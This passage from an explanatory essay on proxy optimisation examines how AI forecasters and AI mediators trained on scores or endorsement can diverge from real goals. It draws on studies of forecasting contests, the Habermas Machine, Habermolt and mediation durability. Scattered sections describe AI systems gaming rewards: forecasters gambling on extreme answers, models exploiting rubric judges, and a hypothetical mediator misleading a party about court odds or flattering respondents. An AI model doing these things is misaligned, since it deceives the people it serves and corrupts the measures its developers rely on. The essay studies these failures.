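|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 59% | 16% | 25% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% |

A standard formula gives the number of trials of each strategy needed to tell them apart reliably:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equally good strategies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 390. Larger differences need far fewer trials, and about 20 of each strategy are enough to separate 90% from 50%.

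A model that forecasts thousands of separate events can learn from very noisy results. But a company enters a new market only a few times, and few governments face even ten similar border disputes. Results from so few cases can reveal a disastrous strategy, but they rarely show which of two reasonable strategies is better.

### Errors that more cases don't remove

Luck averages out only when the cases are independent and the comparison is fair. Otherwise, a larger sample can make people more confident in the wrong answer.

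One problem is that nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Suppose a ministry mostly negotiates in easy disputes and mostly imposes sanctions in hard ones, and sanctions work slightly better in both kinds of dispute.

| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation (80% of uses in easy disputes) | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Sanctions (20% of uses in easy disputes) | 75% | 35% | 43% |

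An adviser trained on the overall success rates would learn to recommend negotiation, even though sanctions work better in both kinds of dispute. A million more cases wouldn't correct this if the ministry kept choosing between negotiation and sanctions the same way. It would have to compare results among similar disputes or make the choice at random.

Results tell us less about a strategy when they are correlated. For example, a single oil shock can decide the success of dozens of economic plans. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ (rho), the results are only as informative about a strategy's success rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 390 results are about as informative as 10 independent ones, and adding more results can't raise that number above 10.

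Good and bad results may also arrive at different times. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes this problem in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves no. The forecast from those two weeks would determine the whole score if the event happened, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 74%. A government would create the same incentive if it rewarded advisers for quick successes and took years to count their failures.

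### Why the top scorer may be a lucky gambler

Choosing whoever has the best record favours people who take big risks. Suppose ten advisers each make ten decisions. Nine are careful, and each of their decisions independently has a 60% chance of success. The tenth bets everything on one event that has an even chance of happening, such as the fall of a foreign government. Each of the tenth adviser's decisions has a 90% chance of success if the event happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, for an average of only 50%. Yet the tenth adviser finishes alone in first place about 31% of the time, while each careful adviser does so less than 8% of the time.

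The gambler's results vary the most, so the worst adviser is the likeliest to come first, much like the losing options in Arbital's example.

Sempere and Lawsen show that prizes for the top places have this effect in forecasting contests. They simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. Skilled forecasters who randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50% were the most likely to reach the top five. Unskilled forecasters came next, then skilled ones who slightly exaggerated all their forecasts. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely. On a true coin flip, an honest 50% always gives a Brier score of 0.25, while an extreme answer gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, for a worse average of 0.5. But half the time, the extreme answer moves the forecaster ahead of honest rivals.

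The gamble works even better when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that, in September 2024, forecasts American politics and the economy in 2025. An honest forecaster averages its predictions across both possible winners of the presidential election, while a gambler assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. If the odds are even, the gambler does very well half the time and very badly the other half. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described a similar approach: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning."

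Paleka and colleagues also analyse a simpler case. A single hidden coin flip decides whether every event in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. The honest forecast is 50%, which gives an average log score of −0.69 (closer to zero is better). A forecaster who always says two-thirds averages −0.64 if that is the true chance and −0.87 if it is not, or about −0.75 overall. But if another forecaster always says one-third, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

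Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's models gamble this way, because their forecasts are not very consistent with each other. But even if no model gambles deliberately, a developer who tests many models with different biases is likely to pick one whose bias happened to suit that year's events. Training on average scores has the same weakness if all the questions come from one year, since the model can learn to treat the election result as certain. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each, so that no single event decides every test.

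### Scoring the reasoning instead

An alternative is to grade the reasoning before anyone knows the result, which rules out outcome bias. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes the most direct test of this in forecasting, which used a system called DeepForecaster.

The researchers first examined 150 runs by leading AI systems on 30 live Polymarket questions, looking for errors such as overstated evidence and unjustified changes in probability. Runs with errors picked the correct outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that results can't reveal bad reasoning, but the errors may also have had little effect on the forecasts. The sample is also small. Even if the runs were independent and split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

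DeepForecaster searches the web in stages. After each stage it writes its evidence and current probabilities in a notebook, then discards the raw search results. An AI judge grades each stage on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. Each of the five parts has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The reward is the share of the 30 possible points, so 24 points give a reward of 0.8. A serious violation, such as an invented fact, makes the reward −1 regardless of the other grades. The judge can't base its grades on the result, because the events haven't happened yet.

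The researchers first taught a 35-billion-parameter model to use the notebook by having it imitate examples. They then trained it with the rubric reward on 680 questions, using two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
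| After learning to use the notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Original model, PPO rubric training without the notebook | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

The second and third rows give the clearest estimate of the rubric's effect, since both models used the notebook. The improvement was 0.041 on ForecastBench and 0.015 on Polymarket. The Polymarket improvement could easily be luck. If the two models' scores on a question typically differ by 0.15, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.013 over 126 questions. The improvement with GRPO was smaller on both tests, and PPO without the notebook didn't help.

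Some of the improvement may come from copying prediction markets. The rubric gives credit for basing a probability on a market price, among other things, and the models could search for prices. In one case, the GRPO version first gave a 4% chance that a television character would say "leprechaun". It then read about the show, found a high price on Polymarket and raised its forecast to 94%.

The study shows that a model can become a better forecaster without learning any results during training. It doesn't show that grading the reasoning works better than training on results, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on results. The Polymarket events were due the next day and the ForecastBench questions resolved within about two weeks, so the study also doesn't test long-range decisions, where a substitute for results would be most useful.

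*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared methods for deciding when to intervene in a sequence of decisions. An AI judge gave the highest rating to the method with the worst outcomes, which recommended too many interventions but explained them fluently. The study covered one task and one type of judge, and the researchers themselves defined which outcomes counted as good.

### When a flawed rubric is still better than results

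The ideal grade for a reasoning step is how much that step raises the expected final score. The DeepForecaster paper proves that such grades would teach the model the same thing on average as final results, with less noise, because they exclude the luck that comes after the step. A real rubric has errors, so using one replaces some of the noise in final results with bias.

Which is worse depends on how often the decision repeats. If strategies with 60% and 50% success rates are each tried n times, the measured difference between them is typically off by about 70/√n percentage points.

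| Trials of each strategy | Typical error from using results |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points |
| 390 | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points |

After ten trials of each, a rubric that misjudges the difference by 20 points is still slightly more accurate than the results, but after 10,000 it is far less accurate. Training on results is therefore better for short-range forecasts, while even a mediocre rubric may be better for rare strategic decisions. This comparison assumes that the rubric's error stays the same, but the error can grow during training as the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

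## How AI mediators are trained and scored on agreement

No later event shows whether a compromise was the right one, so developers of AI mediators usually ask whether the people involved accept what the mediator writes. The best-documented example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind trained on people's ratings and rankings. They then measured several effects they hadn't trained it to produce.

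### How the system writes a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. Most worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to privatize the National Health Service. Each question took about 15 minutes.

One model drafts statements from the participants' written opinions, and a second, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines these predictions and selects the statements the group will see. The participants then rate and rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. They criticize the winning statement, the system revises it, and they vote again.

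The Schulze method compares candidate drafts two at a time. If a majority prefers one draft to each of the others, that draft wins. The method also prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

Both models started as copies of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the drafting model to imitate statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality, and trained the reward model on the participants' rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later paper by many of the same researchers, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The small reward model also predicted endorsement better than a much larger general-purpose model without this training, so a model can learn to predict endorsement well from a few thousand people.

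Training therefore optimized the system for predicted endorsement. The participants' real vote gives some protection because a draft that exploits the reward model's mistakes still has to win them over. The vote doesn't help if participants like the wrong kind of statement.

### What participants preferred

To compare the system with people, the researchers randomly chose a mediator from each of 75 six-person groups. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus each time the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with professionals.

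The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements got higher ratings. But even after the researchers adjusted for length, participants endorsed the AI's statements more strongly.

The critiques helped too. In three large sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To check whether participants simply liked a statement more after working on it, the researchers ran 50 further groups, which ranked statements that used their critiques above statements that ignored them.

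### What the researchers measured separately

The system had learned to maximize something close to endorsement, so three other measurements are better evidence of whether it had learned to mediate well.

When 155 outsiders compared the AI's statements with those of the human mediators, they found the AI's clearer, more informative and less like the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

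Second, the researchers asked participants for their position on each issue before and after the discussion. They scored each group's agreement by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points after the discussion. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 75 groups, whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, showed no such change.

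The fall in division doesn't depend on AI, since the researchers saw a similar shift in rounds that the human mediator won. It also doesn't show that people moved towards better views, because the system has no fact-checker and a group with mistaken opinions can converge on a mistaken statement.

Third, the researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. They used a model that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the text towards the minority. The participants themselves more often moved towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

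These results are evidence against the worry that a mediator trained on endorsement will simply flatter the majority, but they provide less evidence about whether the statements commit the group to anything.

### When a vague statement wins

Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 5. One is specific, "We should lower the voting age to 16 before the next election," and the other is vague, "Young people deserve a stronger voice in politics."

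| Statement | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 | 3.6 |
| Vague | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |

The vague statement has the higher average rating, although it leaves the question undecided. It also wins under a rule based only on the least satisfied person's rating, which is 4 for the vague statement and 2 for the specific one.

The Habermas Machine avoids this particular result because it counts rankings. Two people prefer the specific statement, two prefer the vague one and the third person is indifferent, so the vote is tied. If the third person slightly preferred the specific statement, it would win. Rankings also make exaggeration less useful. If the system averaged ratings, the first person could rate the vague statement 1 instead of 4, which would cut its average to 3.4, and the specific one would win. The same exaggeration wouldn't change the first person's ranking,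 which already puts the specific statement first.

But a vague statement can win a ranked vote when there are several specific alternatives. Suppose two people want to lower the voting age, two want compulsory civics lessons and one wants a youth parliament. All five rank the vague statement second. It then beats each of the first two proposals by three votes to two and the youth parliament by four to one, so the Schulze method selects it even though it is nobody's first choice. The more drafts a system generates, the more likely it is to produce one that everyone finds tolerable as a second choice.

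The published results don't show whether this happened in the experiments. The outsiders' ratings suggest that the AI's statements weren't empty compared with what people wrote, but a statement can be informative about a group's views without resolving the question. The analysis of positions found that 96% of the statements fell within the range of the group's opinions, but a statement could land in the middle either because it proposes a real compromise or because it avoids taking a side.

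### Habermolt and the cost of being specific

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) measured vagueness directly in *HABERMOLT*. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a profile of the user's views and writes opinions from it, often while the user is away. Agents can also propose group statements. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings.

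The researchers compared the winning statements from ten deliberations with those from nine other methods. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each statement on representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, they used each agent's profile and opinion to judge whether the statement fitted that agent better than a baseline statement written by one model alone. They scored actionability from 1 to 5. A call for transparent and accountable AI systems scores 2, because it doesn't specify who must do what. A rule that a civil servant could turn into a regulation without further interpretation scores 4.

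| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, with instructions to name specific measures | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents propose and vote | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

The agents' winning statements were the most representative but still vague, even though the agents had instructions to write specific statements and rank vague ones low. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between being representative and being specific. A statement that everyone recognizes as their own has to stay close to what they already share, and naming a deadline or an institution gives someone a reason to object.

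The size of that trade-off depends on the judge. GPT rated the specific statements much less representative than the agents' winning statements, while Claude rated them only slightly less representative and much more actionable. Voting can't be the only cause of the vagueness, because the baseline statement involved no vote and scored even lower. Ten deliberations with two AI judges show only that a popular statement can be vague.

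One remedy is to have a model rewrite the winning statement in more specific terms. The group would then have to vote again, since nobody would have endorsed the new details.

Habermolt's scores also depend on whether the agents represent their users' views. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, though only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words. Agents that share a model's habits will agree easily, whatever their users think. Users rarely check what their agents write, and only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion that their agent had submitted. Their corrections often softened claims that the agent had made too strong. A high representativeness score therefore means that an AI judge matched a statement to a profile written by another AI,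 and the user may not endorse the statement.

### Adding other goals to the score

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, warns against "over-optimizing for agreement" and proposes to choose the statement s that maximizes

α × Endorse(s) + β × Coverage(s) + γ × Diversity(s) − δ × Erasure(s)

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each main cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how far the statement leaves out important critiques. The weights α, β, γ and δ set how much each term counts, and facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on limits for these weights before the discussion starts.

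This proposal has no test results, and it addresses missing views more than missing decisions. All three added terms measure how similar the statement's wording is to what participants wrote, so a statement that mentions every position and chooses none could score well on all of them. Zaghouani would also require each statement to name the conflicts it leaves unresolved, which would at least make the lack of a decision visible. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists whether a process produces substantive decisions separately from whether it represents the population. A test of a mediator could similarly report actionability alongside endorsement.

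### Objections to agreement as the goal

Some critics think that choosing a better score would not fully solve the problem. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusiveness and the kind of rationality it assumes. Volpe thinks these problems bear on people's practical autonomy, roughly their ability to reason for themselves about what to do.

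Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the Habermas Machine a kind of "deliberation without citizens". Participants never argue with each other. The critics say that if participants change their minds, the cause is an algorithm's calculation of what they will accept, not a better argument from a fellow citizen. On their reading, Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, not as the goal of deliberation.

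They also object to how the questions were chosen. A language model generated them from examples of divisive issues, so the process can't easily challenge what everybody already accepts. Palomo Hernández points out in a separate article, *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the designers removed questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. This makes sense in an experiment, but it means the results come from disputes that are probably easier to mediate than many real ones.

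Oleart and Palomo Hernández also raise two political objections that a better score wouldn't answer. They think small panels of individuals, with or without AI, draw attention away from parties, unions and social movements, which can organize people to contest decisions. They add that technology companies benefit from appearing to help democracy.

Participants write opinions and critiques, and the experiments show that the critiques improved the result, so the claim that participants only rank statements is too strong. The objection about argument is harder to dismiss, because the comparison groups read each other's opinions but couldn't reply to them. The study therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary discussion would have reduced division as much as the AI mediator did, or for better reasons.

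### How the developers answer

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* appeared in January 2026, though the team had presented a version in April 2025. It doesn't cite Volpe or Oleart and Palomo Hernández, but it addresses several of the objections they raise.

The developers define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A useful statement can therefore record both where a group agrees and where it disagrees, giving the group an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. The developers present the system's statements as proposals for people to revise or reject, not as binding policies. On this view, the vague statement in the example isn't a failure if the group only wanted a starting point, but it is a failure if a minister reads 100% approval as support for a particular law.

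Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argued that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The developers agree that private, written mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person, but point out that it also reduces the social pressure to say what others want to hear. They write that it is an open empirical question whether a proposal needs that trust to work in practice.

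They largely agree with the critics about vagueness. They warn that using the same method in large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Nobody can easily check a summary of a thousand opinions, so a bland or invented one might go unnoticed.

The developers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table. It would then combine the tables in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make errors easier to find. However, the system would select for endorsement three times, and each selection could remove details that somebody dislikes. The developers call for testing the idea in real settings.

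Participants might also misrepresent their views. Ranked voting limits exaggeration in the vote, but the reward model predicts rankings from what people write, so someone who writes that only one outcome is acceptable might shift both the drafts and the predicted votes. The model may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The election could then represent them badly even though it counts every vote equally.

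### From shared statements to disputes and negotiations

The developers suggest, more speculatively, that AI could help political parties or governments negotiate the text of an agreement, perhaps only in the first phase. Their experiments are limited evidence for this because no law or contract depended on what the groups endorsed. Negotiators also have more to gain from bluffing than the participants did, and they can walk away.

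Other recent tests of AI in group decisions define success differently. Low and colleagues describe 2025 work by Jarrett and colleagues in which an agent standing in for a person succeeds if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person taking part. This is a better standard for a negotiating agent than the agreement rate, because an agent that gives away too much to get a deal would fail. DeliberationBench, also from 2025, tests AI models that deliberate with each other. Zaghouani reports that choosing the best of several answers outperformed the best deliberation method by a factor of six. The benchmark involves no human parties, so it can't show whether a model can settle a dispute between people.

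A mediator scored on its agreement rate could secure a clearly worded agreement by misleading one side about its chances in court. Suppose a contractor claims $10,000 from a customer and has a 60% chance of winning in court, where each side would pay $1,000 in costs. The contractor can expect to gain $5,000 by going to court, and the customer can expect to lose $7,000. Any settlement between those amounts leaves both better off. But if the mediator convinces the contractor that the chance of winning is only 30%, the expected gain from court appears to be $2,000, and the contractor might accept $3,000.

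The agreement rate counts a settlement of $3,000 and one of $6,000 as equally successful. The contractor might report being satisfied with the lower one. To detect the difference, a test would need to record what each party could have expected without a deal and whether the mediator described those prospects accurately. Researchers can do this in a simulated dispute, where they set the odds themselves. In a real dispute, the odds are a matter of judgment, and the mediator may be a party's main source of advice about them.

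## Whether reaching agreement predicts a settlement that lasts

An agreement rate counts a deal as a success on the day the parties accept it. Researchers have sometimes gone back months or years later to see what became of deals reached through human mediators. A judge can impose a ruling on an unwilling party, but a mediator, as *Mediation in Small Claims Court* points out, needs the consent of both sides. There is good reason to expect agreement to be a useful sign that a deal will last, because people who have consented to terms ought to be readier to keep them.

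### Community and court mediation

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, recorded 73 sessions at a community mediation centre in Buffalo, New York. In most cases one person, the complainant, had a grievance against another, the respondent. They met a mediator once, for about 75 minutes. The researchers interviewed both people straight afterwards and again four to eight months later.

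The parties reached agreement in 63 of the 73 cases, or 86%. But only about 60% of the people Pruitt and colleagues spoke to at the second interview said the other side had complied. If that share applies to all 63 agreements, about half of the 73 cases produced an agreement that the other side kept. About three-quarters of people reported no new problems, and equal numbers called the relationship pleasant and unpleasant.

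The researchers then looked for features of the session or the agreement that predicted these results.

| Feature | Link with long-term success |
|---|---|
| The agreement solved the immediate problems | None found |
| The agreement was clear and feasible | None found |
| The two people worked on the problem together | Complainants saw better relations |
| The respondent thought the mediation was fair | Better compliance, better relations and fewer new problems, according to complainants |
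| The respondent thought all the problems had come out | The same three benefits, according to complainants |

The link with fairness is reasonably convincing because respondents judged the fairness and complainants judged the results, so one person's good mood can't explain it. But respondents who already meant to cooperate may have been more inclined to call the session fair. With only 63 agreements, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could have missed a weak link between how good an agreement's terms were and whether it lasted. Only ten cases ended without a deal, which is too few to show much about whether having a deal is better than having none.

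Working on the problem together also makes agreement more likely, according to *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, which covers 73 hearings at two centres in New York State. Agreement and good relations may therefore go together partly because working on the problem together leads to both. A mediator who gets agreement another way, such as by wearing people down, would raise the agreement rate without improving relations, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

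Satisfaction isn't an independent check on the agreement rate. *Disputant Perceptions of and Satisfaction with a Community Mediation Program*, which surveyed 108 participants, found that people were more satisfied when mediation had resolved their conflict. Satisfaction can also differ widely from whether the dispute was resolved. Cook, Roehl and Sheppard (1980) followed up cases from new mediation centres in Atlanta, Kansas City and the Los Angeles area after about six months. Of those who had mediated, 86% were satisfied with the agreement, and between 69% and 90% said the other side had complied. Of those who had gone to court, 33% were satisfied with the outcome, but 70% of those who had gone to trial said the dispute was resolved.

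Other studies found less difference between mediation and court. *Mediation of Interpersonal Disputes* (Clarke, Valente and Mace, 1992) compared three North Carolina counties that offered mediation with three that didn't, and found high satisfaction with both mediation and litigation. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* reviews some studies that found better compliance and fewer repeat lawsuits after mediation, and others that found no such advantage.

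Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* averaged many such results. Mediation had small positive effects on settlement (0.11), perceived fairness (0.14) and perceived compliance (0.16), where 0 means no difference. Researchers have measured settlement, the proxy, far more often than whether settlements last. The settlement figure combines 20 results and the compliance figure only five, and just one result concerned long-term satisfaction.

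Some critics think that the pursuit of settlements has changed mediation. Court programmes have given disputants a smaller role, favoured mediators who assess each case's merits, and held fewer joint sessions. Welsh argues in *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation* that courts should expect mediation to provide procedural justice, a process that people experience as fair. The Buffalo results support this argument, since people who never meet can't work on the problem together and have less chance to raise all the issues.

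The best-controlled long-term evidence comes from child custody disputes. *Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports a study that randomly assigned families to mediation or litigation and followed them for 12 years. Parents who didn't live with their children stayed in closer contact and were more involved in their lives if they had mediated, and mediation didn't increase conflict between the parents. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by easier families choosing mediation. The study shows that mediation can have lasting benefits, but not that the families who agreed most readily did best.

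### Leverage that fades

A government mediating a war can offer aid, threaten sanctions or send troops to get the parties to sign, options that a volunteer mediator in Buffalo lacks. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley made the best-known argument that mediation can produce agreements too easily, and he based it on these tools.

*Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) used data on international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helped the parties find terms both could accept, but could also leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached without a mediator. Beardsley argues that mediators create artificial incentives to sign, and that the terms no longer satisfy the parties as the mediator's influence wanes and the parties' demands change. In later work, Beardsley estimated that mediation loses its benefit after about four and a half years.

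Suppose a government values the terms of a peace agreement at 50 points a year and expects a return to war to be worth 60 after losses, so it won't sign. A mediator then offers aid worth 25 points in the first year and 5 points less each year after that. The last column shows what happens if the government's army also grows stronger.

| Year | Keeping the agreement | War, constant prospects | War, improving prospects |
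|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 63 |
| 3 | 65 | 60 | 66 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 69 |
| 5 | 55 | 60 | 72 |

The government has a reason to break the agreement in the fifth year, or in the third if its prospects in war improve. Without the aid, it would have signed only if the terms were worth at least 60. An agreement reached under pressure is therefore weaker evidence that the parties find its terms acceptable, but it raises the agreement rate just as much.

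Rwanda is the worst case in Beardsley's *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013). Outside governments pressed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised peacekeepers to guarantee them. The accords would have counted as a success on the day they were signed, but the mediators' involvement then declined, and the peacekeeping force was weak and slow to arrive. Hutu extremist militias, whom the peace process had left out, established their dominance and carried out the genocide of 1994.

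*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley et al., 2006) compares styles of mediation in the same set of crises. Manipulation, in which the mediator uses rewards and threats, did most to produce formal agreements, while facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, did most to produce lasting reductions in tension. A mediator trained only on agreement rates would therefore learn to use threats and rewards even where the goal was lasting calm.

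Reid (2015) found a similar pattern in civil wars between 1989 and 2006. According to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, mediators with material power were more likely to obtain an agreement. But agreements lasted more than twice as long when the mediator had what Reid calls credibility leverage, which comes from knowledge of the conflict and visible commitment to the peace process.

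An agreement with a 20% chance of collapsing each year lasts five years on average and has a 33% chance of surviving its first five years. Halving the yearly risk doubles the average to ten years and raises the chance of surviving five to 59%. Even with a difference this large, researchers would need to follow about 50 agreements of each kind for five years to detect it reliably, by the formula used earlier for comparing two strategies.

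### The terms and who enforces them

Peace also depends on what the agreement contains. In *Scraps of Paper*, Fortna (2003) tested whether strong agreements are merely reached where war was unlikely to resume anyway. After adjusting for factors such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and the two sides' relative power, Fortna found that stronger agreements were still followed by longer peace. The terms that made a difference included demilitarized zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions to settle disputes.

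This does not contradict Pruitt and colleagues' finding that clear and feasible terms predicted nothing, because a clear promise is different from a means of enforcing it. A demilitarized zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a joint commission can stop an accidental clash from turning into a war. Two armies, unlike neighbours in a dispute, have no court that can force them to comply.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that such measures help but think they are often too weak if one side expects to gain by fighting again. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when third parties had pressured the two sides to stop fighting. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles had consistently gone the same way. In those wars both sides can estimate what more fighting would bring, so they are more likely to settle on terms that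 neither expects to improve by force.

Outside involvement can also make peace last. Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) found that negotiations to end civil wars almost always succeeded when a third party helped to carry out the agreement, and almost always failed otherwise. Rebels who sign usually have to give up their army before they know whether the government will keep its word, so they need someone to protect them in the meantime. This is compatible with Beardsley's argument, which is about outsiders who leave. He suggests that peacekeepers can maintain the pressure present at the signing, but warns that few countries will pay for them indefinitely.

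### Why mediators may get the hardest cases

Nobody assigns mediators to wars at random, which is a problem for all of these comparisons. If mediators mostly get the hard cases, mediation will look harmful even if it makes no difference, just as sanctions looked worse than negotiation in the earlier example because the ministry used them mostly in hard disputes.

In *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, Gartner and Bercovitch (2006) analysed more than 1,400 settlements and found that mediated ones were more likely to be short-lived, except where they involved nonstate actors such as rebel groups. They think much of this pattern arises because mediated disputes tend to be more difficult, and they argue that mediation itself helps settlements last by resolving underlying issues. One of their methods, a Heckman model, estimates which disputes get a mediator in one equation and which settlements fail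 early in another, while allowing for unmeasured features that influence both.

Mediation can also look too effective because of which disputes get mediated. In *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), Beardsley found that mediation tends to occur when a dispute is manageable enough that success is likely, or when a party has a devious motive, such as stalling. His example of a manageable dispute is the one between Egypt and Israel, which President Carter mediated at Camp David in 1978. Egypt's president had already visited Jerusalem in 1977, so peace was a real possibility before the talks began, and Carter can easily get too much credit. The many failed attempts to end the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo are equally weak evidence about the mediators, because seven states and several rebel groups were fighting and some had reasons to negotiate in bad faith.

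*Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) also makes the comparison fairer, by matching ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 that involved outside pressure with similar ones that didn't. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. The first finding supports Werner and Yuen, but the last shows that pressure doesn't always weaken an agreement. Peace may last longer after military pressure because a country that has already used force is more likely to stay and enforce the result.

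Neither method can fully correct for what researchers can't observe. *Will we see helping hands* reports that a two-stage model predicted fairly well when civil wars would attract mediators, but notably less well how the mediation would turn out. The outcome may depend on private information, such as how long each side thinks it can keep fighting. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) also note that researchers who study mediation tend to examine whether the parties signed an agreement and pay little attention to whether peace lasted. The economist Dominic Rohner, who reviewed this literature, concludes that a causal effect of mediation has been difficult to establish. The evidence that agreement doesn't reliably predict a lasting settlement is therefore stronger than the evidence that mediators make settlements fragile.

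### What people can measure at the signing

A developer who can't wait five years could record more than whether the parties agreed. In a private dispute, the most informative early question may be whether the respondent found the process fair and had a chance to raise every problem. Endorsement scores for AI mediators mainly measure how far people accept a text. In a peace negotiation, a tester could check whether the agreement includes monitoring and guarantees, whether each side would have signed without rewards or threats, and whether the outsiders who promised to help have committed people and money.

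These signs predicted durability in agreements brokered by human mediators who hadn't been trained to maximize them. An AI mediator rewarded for perceived fairness could learn to flatter the people surveyed, and one rewarded for including a joint commission could add one to every agreement, whether or not anyone would fund or attend it. The Arusha Accords came with a promise of peacekeepers, so a checklist of promises would have counted a guarantee that largely failed to arrive.

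Durability is an imperfect goal too. Beardsley thinks mediators should use strong leverage when it can stop mass killing, even if the resulting peace is more fragile. The Dayton Accords, which Richard Holbrooke negotiated while NATO bombed Serbian positions, ended the killing in Bosnia, though in 2013 Beardsley still saw a real risk of renewed conflict. A score based only on years of peace would undervalue the lives saved. Gurses, Rost and McLeod (2008) note in *Mediating Civil War Settlements and the Duration of Peace* that studies often find peace lasts longer after a decisive victory, so such a score could also favour domination over compromise.

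## Detecting and limiting these failures when the right answer is unknown

Training on a proxy often improves a model at first and then teaches it to exploit the grader's mistakes. The developer wants the version from just before actual performance declines, but can't identify it from the score, which keeps rising.

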